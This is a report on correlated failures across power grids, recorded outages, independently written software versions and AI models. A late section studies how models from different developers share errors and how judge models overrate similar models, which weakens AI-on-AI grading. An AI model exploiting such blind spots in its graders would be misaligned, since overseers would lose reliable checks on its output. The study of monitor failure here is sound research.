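| Effect of a power failure on communications | Effect of a communications failure on power | Result of more coupling |
|---|---|---|
| None, because batteries always work | Operators lose sight and control of the node | Safer |
| Node fails with a probability equal to the share of local demand lost | Operators lose sight and control of the node | Safer |
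| Node always fails | Power node shuts down at once | Less safe |

They measured safety as the chance that the grid still served at least half its original demand after the cascade. When they ran Buldyrev and colleagues' model on the same networks, more coupling always made collapse more likely. An intermediate amount of coupling was not best in any of these cases, unlike in the sandpile model.

Comparing the second and third assumptions is the most informative, because the grid, the control network and the initial damage are the same in both cases. Coupling becomes harmful when losing communications shuts down a power node and a power failure always cuts off communications. Together, these two rules create a dependency link in Buldyrev and colleagues' sense. Under the milder rules, a power node that loses contact keeps running without supervision, and the help operators can give elsewhere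 outweighs the extra failures.

Korkali and colleagues call the third assumption unrealistic for power grids. Control equipment almost always has backup batteries, and a substation does not switch off because its data link is down. Lost communications can still delay repairs, as they reportedly did after Italy's 2003 blackout, but this prolongs a blackout rather than spreading it. These are good reasons to doubt that the sudden collapse at 39 percent describes a real grid. However, the simulations favour coupling because every cascade starts with random node failures and the control centre always sends sensible commands. They do not test an attack that spreads through the control network, or a software fault that sends the same wrong command to every station.

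For other pairs of networks, the effect of the connection depends on what a component does when its partner fails. If each component stops as soon as its partner fails, the model of Buldyrev and colleagues is a reasonable guide, especially when partners are far apart and the two networks have different layouts. If a component can continue alone for a while, the benefits of the connection may outweigh the risk. This can change during a single emergency. A control computer with a four-hour battery doesn't need the grid during a short blackout, but it needs the grid again if the blackout outlasts the battery.

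## What recorded failures show

Unlike modellers, who choose the cause of a joint failure, investigators of a real one have to work it out, often from the statements of companies with reasons to say little. Five questions are worth asking about each failure: what the failed components shared, what set the failure off, what spread from one component to another, what stopped it, and how good the evidence is. The evidence is very good for the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 and much thinner for a morning in September 2026 when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down.

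### The CrowdStrike update

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine data file to Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on customers' computers. Windows machines that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again every time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Airlines, hospitals and banks ran many of them.

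CrowdStrike explained the defect in a root cause analysis the following month. The file contained a rule that needed 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the missing value, it read memory outside the permitted range, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole machine crashed. Earlier rules of the same type had accepted anything in the twenty-first position, so Falcon had never had to read that value. Testing and months of ordinary use had therefore revealed nothing wrong, as is often the case before a common shock.

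The failure later spread within the organisations that used the crashed computers, though no crashed computer directly harmed another. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-scheduling software could not catch up with the backlog. CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected machines that had been switched off or offline. Machines stuck in a loop of crashes could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

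Few people dispute that a single file caused the failure. It crashed Windows computers at companies that had little else in common, while Macs and Linux machines running CrowdStrike's Falcon software kept working.

### Microsoft's November outage

The Microsoft 365 outage of November 12, 2026 involved both a shared defect and contagion. Outlook, Teams and many other services depended on the same networking gateway servers. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that a bug had been in those servers since July, and that the outage spread worldwide when safeguards meant to contain regional problems failed. Users in 74 countries and territories lost service for nearly 24 hours.

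Microsoft gave three causes, listed in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026): a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and an unrelated loss of capacity. This resembles the pattern Perrow described, in which several faults combine by chance. Overload then prolonged the failure. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that traffic overwhelmed the servers during recovery.

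This account comes from Microsoft, which has the best data but also an interest in how the events are presented. Reports give the same outline but differ on details. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) describes two bugs, one of which appeared only the day before.

Haranas also names OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, among the organisations affected, but does not say how they were affected. The services that failed were mostly email, meetings and office software. A company can lose these while its models keep running, so the report is not evidence that ChatGPT or Claude stopped working.

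### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the trading in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Investors were already nervous about European debt when a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

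That rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought some of the contracts and then began trading them among themselves. Volume rose, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

The fall spread to individual shares partly because traders bought the cheap futures and sold the shares in the index. Many firms had also set their programs to stop trading after an unusually large price move. Each pause was a reasonable precaution, but the firms were watching the same prices and stopped trading at about the same time, and some shares briefly traded for a penny.

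An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, and futures prices then began to recover. Many shares kept falling for several more minutes, until enough buyers returned.

The regulators had detailed trading records, so the sequence of events is well established, but the importance of each step is not. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. The same behaviour had done no comparable damage on the previous three days. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and argued that these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the next year, but people still disagree about how much his orders mattered. Even with such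 good records, it took five years to charge one suspected contributor, so explanations offered on the day of an outage deserve some caution.

### Hedge funds with the same positions

The losses of August 2007 are harder to explain because hedge funds don't publish their positions. Between August 7 and 9, several quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models, suffered unprecedented losses. They held shares ranked highly by their models and bet against a similar value of other shares, so a general rise or fall in the market should have had little effect on them.

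Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reproduced the episode with a simple strategy that bought each day's losing shares and bet against the winners. It lost 6.85 percent over the three days to Thursday and gained 5.92 percent on Friday. Funds magnified such returns by borrowing. A fund that held four dollars of shares and four dollars of opposite bets for each dollar of its own capital would have lost a quarter of that capital by Thursday evening. Keeping its positions through Friday's rebound would have reduced the loss to about 7 percent, while halving them on Thursday night to limit the danger would have left it down about 16 percent.

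Khandani and Lo's explanation is that one or more large portfolios were sold in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses in other markets. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and some of those funds then had to sell too. On this account, the shared dependency was the similar positions, so funds that had picked the same shares by hand, without computer models, would also have lost money.

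The rebound is good evidence for this. Price moves caused by bad news about the companies would probably not have reversed in a day, whereas prices should recover once forced selling stops. But Khandani and Lo inferred the selling from simulated returns and presented the explanation as a hypothesis. In a later paper, they found signs that the selling had begun in July. They also found signs that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back from August 8, which suggests that their withdrawal was partly to blame, along with the funds' similarity.

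### Three AI services on one morning

On September 3, 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok had overlapping outages. The times below are in UTC and come from the providers' status updates and statements. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) preserves Anthropic's updates, and its *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) preserves OpenAI's. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives times for all three outages.

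| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Provider's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | About 13:30 | 17:05 | Outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT | 14:43 | 16:55 | Routing error |

Each provider ended its own outage. Anthropic deployed a fix, SpaceXAI restored its systems in Memphis, and OpenAI fixed the routing error at about 15:17, though its status page recorded later errors.

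Claude and Grok have a documented shared dependency. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes a Memphis data centre that SpaceXAI owns and Anthropic uses, under a May 2026 agreement that covers all of the site's computing capacity. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*), but it did not name them, and Anthropic did not blame an outside provider. If Anthropic was using all of Colossus 1, Grok was presumably running on other machines. To disrupt both services, a single fault would then have had to affect something outside those machines, such as a power supply or a network connection. A shared cause is plausible, but neither company has confirmed it.

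ChatGPT's problems began 80 minutes after Claude's. ITPro reports that some users suggested people who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. That would be contagion, as with the diverted patients, but OpenAI blamed a routing error.

OpenAI's earlier reports don't settle the matter, because they make both internal and external causes realistic. OpenAI (2026) reported that on July 14 a change to its own traffic routing sent too many requests to too few servers and disrupted ChatGPT for 40 minutes. Nine days later, failed maintenance at an infrastructure provider cut traffic to one region, and the provider's automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of disruption, according to OpenAI (2026).

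No common cause has been established for the three overlapping outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation of one, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* concluded that the timing could be a coincidence or could reflect a dependency that public status pages don't show. ITPro found no reported downtime at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally. Some news reports added Google's Gemini as a fourth failure based on user complaints, but Google had not acknowledged an incident.

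The timing of the outages can prove little, as a calculation shows. Suppose each service has two three-hour outages a month at random times. This probably overstates Grok's downtime, since Outage.Report's *Is Grok down?* lists 14 incidents in 12 months, averaging 28 minutes. All three services would then be down together about once in 200 years. But outages may be more common when traffic is high and engineers are making changes. If they all began within the same 60 hours of each week, the three would overlap about once in 26 years. And if the Memphis outage also hit Claude, only ChatGPT had to fail by coincidence, with a chance of about 1 in 60 if outages begin at random times, or 1 in 22 if they begin within the busy hours.

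A low probability is evidence against three unrelated outages at random times, but it doesn't show whether the link was a shared fault, diverted users or a busy morning. People also tend to make such calculations only after noticing a coincidence, so the result exaggerates how surprising the coincidence was.

Whether the outages shared a cause made no difference that morning to a company whose only backup was another AI provider. The cause matters for planning, because unrelated outages will rarely coincide again, while a shared dependency can bring down both providers whenever it fails.

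### Six outages in six days

Kerravala lists six outages from a single week, starting with Microsoft's November outage. The others included failures at Workday, which supplies personnel and payroll software, and at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control.

| November 2026 | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft | Software bug and failed safeguards |
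| 13 | Workday | Unintended link between recovery system and live databases |
| 13 | FAA | Overloaded routers |
| 16 | United Airlines | Unspecified technology problem |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| 17 | Apple | Internal update |

Many people suspected that hackers or runaway AI agents had caused the outages. Walker reported for Axios that the outages probably weren't connected and that there was no evidence of AI-assisted hacking. The cluster is a useful test because anyone who takes shared dependencies seriously will be tempted to see one behind it.

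An analyst judging whether a cluster of failures exceeds chance should first count the separate failures and ignore the number of complaints. Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of problems, received nearly 6 million from the United States in the week ending November 16, the most in a year. But Deutscher says Microsoft's email service has 450 million users, so a single fault can produce an enormous number of reports. JPMorgan's bug also disrupted payments involving other banks, but it still counts as one failure even if those banks' customers complained too. According to Walker, there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five.

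If failures are independent and arrive at a steady average rate, the number in each period follows the Poisson distribution used earlier for random links. With an average of five, three or fewer outages occur in 27 percent of 30-day periods, so the month was slightly quiet. Even if the month's three outages all fell in one week, that would be unremarkable, because the weekly average is 1.17 and three or more occur in about 11 percent of weeks, or six weeks a year.

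Kerravala's six outages look more striking, but how unusual they are depends on how often such outages normally happen and on whether the analyst asks about those particular six days or any six days in the year. The second question is fairer because people would have noticed the cluster whenever it came.

| Average outages per 30 days | Six or more in six given days | Six or more in some six days of a year |
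|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,700 | 14% |
| 7.5 | 1 in 220 | 62% |
| 10 | 1 in 60 | 94% |

The first row is probably too strict. Kerravala's list includes smaller failures, such as the one at United, which Deutscher says took several applications offline for 30 minutes. It should therefore be compared with the usual number of outages of that size or larger, which must exceed the number of major ones. If that number is ten a month, a year without such a cluster would be the surprise. (Even six days is a choice somebody made after seeing the dates.)

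Unrelated defects can still become more frequent at the same time if conditions worsen for everyone, as the generators' failures did in a heatwave. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, gave an explanation of this kind. AI models have been finding thousands of software vulnerabilities, and Deutscher reports that Clayton said companies were patching them "on much larger scale" than before. Rushed patches can cause outages. Walker wrote that most of the November outages had been attributed to patching, but only Microsoft's and Apple's stated causes include a recent update.

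If patching had doubled the rate of major outages from five to ten per 30 days, the chance of seeing three or fewer in that time would be only about 1 percent. If it had raised the rate by half, the chance would be about 6 percent. The monthly count is therefore hard to reconcile with a doubling, but one month of data can't rule out a modest increase.

### Failures that leave no record

The engineer Liz Fong-Jones told Walker that "No one notices when things go right." Collections of case studies have the same problem, since people write them about disasters. Suppose 90 of 100 large systems have a shared dependency, and ten systems collapse, nine with the dependency and one without. The collapse rate is 10 percent in both groups, so the dependency made no difference, but a casebook would correctly record that 90 percent of the disasters involved one. An investigator can discover that the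 rates are equal only by also counting the systems that did not collapse.

Choosing famous cases also favours failures caused by a single shock. Among equal numbers of the common-shock and beta-binomial systems compared earlier, common-shock systems account for 18 percent of the occasions when at least two of the ten components fail together, but 98 percent of those when at least eight do. A casebook limited to the largest failures would make it seem that nearly all joint failures come from a single shock like the CrowdStrike file.

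Failures that a shared dependency prevented are even harder to count. When drone strikes damaged Amazon's data centres in the Middle East in March 2026, customers moved their work to other Amazon data centres, Haranas reports. The strikes appear in his list of the year's biggest cloud outages, but no list records how many of those customers would have stayed offline longer if they had relied on a single server room of their own. Similarly, a defect in CrowdStrike's security software crashed customers' computers in 2024, after the software had protected them against attacks for years. The crashes can be counted, but the number of successful attacks the software prevented is unknown, so the outage alone can't establish whether those customers would have been safer with a variety of security programs.

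Better records, such as the American nuclear data, cover ordinary failures as well as disasters. That is why shared causes account for only about 2 percent of the failure events in those data for a typical pair, whereas the share would be close to 100 percent in a casebook of joint failures. But the nuclear data include only failures that happened. If engineers found a fault at one plant and corrected it at every plant with the same design, the breakdowns they prevented would not appear in the data.

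## Why independently written programs fail together

Experiments can avoid the gaps in a casebook because researchers run every program on every input and count the successes as well as the failures. Since the 1980s, software engineers have used such experiments to test N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's answer, so a fault in one version does no harm as long as most versions get that input right.

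If versions fail independently, voting is very effective. Suppose each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000. The vote fails when at least two of them do, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They report that some people argued the individual versions could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, and that there was a suggestion to buy them by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its wing flaps, and the system disconnected if the programs' outputs differed by too much.

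### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a small antimissile program. The program takes up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The tests differed for each version so that they would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

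The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 702 of a million inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together on about one input in two million, but they did so on 704 in one million. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

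The programmers' shared classes don't explain why their programs failed together. One of the Virginia versions failed only 71 times, and on all 71 of those inputs two of the California versions also failed.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but can change the answer when the computer rounds. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, looked for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and all 37 occurred on test cases that the first version also failed.

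In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs even when their errors appeared different, because some unusual inputs cause trouble in several parts of a solution. An inspector comparing the code of two such versions might find no common defect.

### The critics and the reply

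Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had measured casual classroom programming. They argued that the programs were short, 200 tests were too few, and nobody had imposed a strict development process. They also said their own experiment, with a stricter process, had found very few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their versions had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the 200 tests were only an entry check after the students' own testing. The UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures were independent, and different faults can make versions fail together. The long UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms, which left the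 programmers less room to differ.

The best answer to the critics came from a NASA team that included one of them, John Kelly. The team analysed 20 programs written under a process close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The objection about program size is harder to dismiss, because the student programs averaged 554 lines. Knight and Leveson had warned that their result might not extend to other applications.

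They had not claimed that voting was useless, either. When they combined their versions in threes, the average fell from about 700 failures per million inputs to about 40. But Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

### Hard inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains why programs should not be expected to fail independently, even when the teams writing them are perfectly isolated. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs competent teams might write for a specification that fail on input x. This share is the item difficulty, or the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on that input.

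Two teams that work separately amount to two random draws from these programs. On a particular input x, both versions fail with probability θ(x)², so for that input their failures are independent. But the system has to handle many inputs. Averaging over them, a single version fails with probability p = E[θ], and two versions fail together with probability

E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ).

The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult (apart from inputs that practically never occur). So in any realistic task, separately written versions should on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

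Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard and defeat a tenth of all programs, while the rest defeat 1 program in 1,000. A million inputs then give these counts:

| Kind of input | Number | One version fails | Two versions both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 990,000 | 990 | 1 |
| Hard | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 1,990 | 101 |

If the versions failed independently, they would fail together on only 4 of a million inputs (p² times a million). The variance in failure probability across inputs accounts for the other 97 joint failures. When one version fails, there is about a one-half chance that the input was hard, which raises the other version's probability of failure from 0.2 percent to 5 percent. The failure correlation ρ is about 0.05. The calculation is the same as for the generators in a heatwave, with a hard input in place of the hot month.

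A misconception that many programmers share also raises θ on the inputs it affects, so ρ alone can't distinguish it from a hard input.

Voting still helps in this example. A three-way vote fails on about 283 of the million inputs, a seventh as many as a single version, but it would fail on only 12 if the versions failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee analyzed a case in which a tenth of all programs fail on each of the hardest inputs and the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed independence would calculate that five versions were enough to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but the system would need seventeen.

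When more than half of all programs fail on an input, a majority vote is more likely to fail on it than a single program. If the share that fail, θ, is 0.6, a three-way vote fails 65 percent of the time, and adding more versions pushes that figure towards 100 percent.

### Deliberately different methods

Teams can also work in deliberately different ways, for example with different programming languages or testing methods. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to this case. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that a version from each method fails on the same input is

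E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose that in the example above, the 1 percent of inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and vice versa. Each version still fails 1,990 times in a million, but the two fail together only 3 times, fewer than the 4 expected under independence. If half of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, they fail together 52 times, about half as often as with a single method but still 13 times the independent figure. Littlewood later obtained a similar result for hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

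Little evidence supports the better-than-independent case. Littlewood and colleagues report a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's data. They report a negative correlation in another experiment, which used deliberately planted errors, but describe that case as rather contrived.

Writing programs by different methods can even make a majority vote among them less reliable. Suppose there are three rare inputs. Programs written by method A always fail on inputs 1 and 2, those by method B on 2 and 3, and those by method C on 1 and 3. A vote among three programs from method A fails on two of these inputs, but a vote among one program from each method fails on all three, because two of the three programs fail on each input.

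Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777, reasoning that it would restrict the communication between software and system engineers that helps them catch errors in the requirements.

### Forty-eight versions by coding agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct programs, make extra versions easy to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five agents running 23 different models, and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran those 48 versions on a million inputs.

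Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. This comparison understates the overlap, because one poor version failed 10,469 times, which raised the expected number. Among the 17 Rust versions, which did not include the poor one, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, compared with 5 expected.

The main cause was a mistake in geometry. Some of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can often contain them. If two points are 2 units apart and the third lies 0.1 above the midpoint between them, all three fit in a circle of radius 1, while the circle through them has a radius of about 5. Ron and colleagues attribute many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. This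 part seems hard rather than ambiguous, because the question itself is clear.

Combining the versions in threes reduced the average from 387 failures per million inputs to 131. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been about 0.45 (3 × 0.000387² × 1,000,000).

The 131 follows from a pattern that fits the published counts: 18 of the 48 versions all fail on the same 419 inputs, and two others both fail on another 10. A three-way vote gets the 419 inputs wrong whenever at least two of its members belong to the 18. That is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups of three, or 31.3 percent, and 31.3 percent of 419 is about 131.

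On this reading, 230 of the average version's 387 failures were on inputs where no other version failed, and voting removed all of them. The other 157 were on inputs where at least one other version also failed, and voting removed only 26 of those. Voting therefore protects very well against a mistake made by only one team, but poorly against a mistake that more than a third of the versions make.

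The same comparison is possible for the earlier experiments, using the average failure rates in Knight and Leveson's reply. These are failures per million inputs:

| Experiment | One version | Three-way vote | Three-way vote if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 versions by students | 702 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 20 versions, NASA | 6,000 | 200 | 110 |
| 48 versions by coding agents | 387 | 131 | 0.45 |

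The figures in the last column are somewhat too high because they treat all versions in an experiment as equally reliable. In each experiment, the vote failed more often than independence predicts but much less often than a single version. The students gained more from voting than the agents did, probably because their joint failures were more scattered. Most of the students' joint failures involved only two or three of the 27 versions.

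Using different agents reduced shared failures only modestly. Among pairs of faulty versions, 55 percent of those from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 percent of those from the same agent.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification is a narrow test, and this one includes geometry that is easy to get wrong. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems chosen for moderate difficulty. Twelve language models wrote solutions in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest.

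Average reliability, judged by whether a solution or a vote passed every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 for single solutions to 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. Nogueira and colleagues calculated that voting among three solutions achieved 43% of the gain that would have been possible if the solutions had failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the solutions came from the same model, these shares fell to 27% and 24%. Sharing a programming language lowered the share less, to 37%, and sharing a prompt style had little effect.

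The calculation of the gain expected from independent programs assumes that every test is equally difficult. Some of the shortfall must therefore come from hard tests of the kind Eckhardt and Lee described, and that part would remain even if the models had nothing in common. Nogueira and colleagues partly allowed for this by analysing overlapping failures on ordinary and extreme inputs separately, and found more overlap than chance predicts on both. The gap between 0.44 and 0.27 is better evidence that sharing a model adds correlation beyond what hard tests cause, because the solutions from one model and from several were written for the same problems.

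Even failures that look different can have one cause. The researchers inspected about 650 faulty solutions by hand. For a problem about which values on a grid were connected, 34 solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall properties, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged.

No combination of models did better than the best model alone. GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, reached 0.98 by itself, and the best pair reached 0.97. Similarly, in Ron and colleagues' experiment, the 11 versions from OpenAI's Codex agent that passed the entry tests failed on none of the million inputs. When the best author is known, using that author's program alone may work better than taking a vote among several programs.

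It is hard to know in advance which versions are flawless. A version that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests, so the entry tests were a poor way to distinguish the flawless versions from those with the circle mistake. A vote is most useful to a buyer who cannot make that distinction. A randomly chosen version was flawless 56 percent of the time, while a randomly chosen group of three made no errors when voting 68 percent of the time.

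More testing may not be enough if the tests have the same author as the program. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent that misreads a specification can write a program and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. A separate agent may repeat the error if it reads the original agent's code or explanation, or perhaps just because it runs on the same model. In their reply, Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests also tend to make the same mistakes as people who write programs. They cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together.

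## Whether different AI models share errors and vulnerabilities

Coding agents from different companies made the same mistake about circles, but that experiment used a single specification. Other researchers, comparing large numbers of models on thousands of questions, consistently find that models from different developers fail on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. These researchers disagree about how much of the overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions.

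### Measures of shared error

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. Both are wrong on 12 questions, and on 8 of those they choose the same wrong answer. The last column below gives the figures for two equally accurate models that fail independently and choose among the wrong options at random.

| Measure | These two models | Independent models |
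|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 12 | 4 |
| Failure correlation, ρ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agreement when both err | 67% | 33% |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | 0.42 | 0 |

Agreement when both models err is calculated only from the 12 joint errors. It measures how similar those errors are, not how often they occur, so two models could have 100 percent agreement on this measure and still rarely fail together.

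Chance-adjusted agreement uses all 100 questions. The two models give the same answer on 80 of them (72 right answers and 8 wrong ones). Independent models would do so on about 65.3, made up of 64 right answers and a third of the 4 joint errors. The measure divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

(0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) introduced a version called CAPA, which uses the probability a model gives each option instead of its final choice. A model that gives two options 51% and 49% then counts as close to one that gives them 49% and 51%.

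When the answers are numbers, researchers can correlate the models' signed errors, or how far each answer was too high or too low. For anyone who depends on several models at once, the most direct measure is the share of cases that every model gets wrong. For example, an applicant screened by ten hiring models can still get an interview unless all ten wrongly reject them.

### Models that miss the same questions

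An early study, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), compared three commercial systems for each of three kinds of input (images, speech and text), using eleven datasets in all. In every setting, all three systems got the same case wrong more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They also all got the same case right more often than independent failures would predict.

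In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more than 350 language models. They used answers from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on the same questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which had 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

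More capable models also tend to be more similar. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. The more accurate models had higher CAPA scores. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for a shared company or design.

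Mistakes in the answer key could produce such a trend by themselves. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 percent of four-option questions, and the models' real errors are independent. Two models that each know 60 percent of the answers then agree on 35 percent of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to chance. Two models that each know 95 percent agree on 87 percent of such questions, because on most of them both models are right and the key is wrong. Chance-adjusted agreement also rises, from 0.01 to 0.26. The trend may still be real, but nobody can judge its size without checking the key.

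Shared errors matter when one model grades another, because a grader that would make the same mistake marks it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that each judge model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found, even after controlling for accuracy, that all nine gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

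*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judge models, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges by the formula for the effective number. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. About half of the mistakes on those 51 items were wrong choices of the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5 percent of all items. This looks more like a shared bias toward that label than a result of the items being difficult in general.

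### Cases that defeat every model

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all failed on the same 160 of more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23 percent of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer on each question. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent.

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models rate résumés and simulated 20 employers, each of which interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so not all of them were rejected in error.

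The correlation between pairs of models does not determine the share of problems that every model fails, as the comparison of a common shock with the beta-binomial model showed. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a test in which all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 3.0 to 8.1 percent. A bell-curve model like those used for loan defaults, fitted to every pairwise correlation, predicted 2.3 percent. A simpler model with one common factor was accurate for pairs but underestimated joint failure across all 67 models by a factor of about 2.5.

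The 5.2 percent figure may be too high. The best model scored only 84 percent on these problems, while DeepSeek reported about 97 percent for its R1 model in January 2025, so the automatic grader probably rejected some correct answers. A problem with a faulty answer key or an unusual answer format would count as one that every model failed.

Chen's most useful result concerns the form of the question. When models answered 79 graduate-level science questions as multiple choice, practically none of the questions defeated all of them. When they had to write out the answers, 10 did, or 12.7 percent. Guessing explains much of the difference. If 50 models know nothing about a four-option question and guess independently, the chance that all of them miss it is less than one in a million. A multiple-choice test can therefore hide joint failures that would appear in ordinary use, where nobody supplies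 the options. (Five language models graded the written answers, so errors shared by the graders could have affected the count.)

### Errors in the same direction

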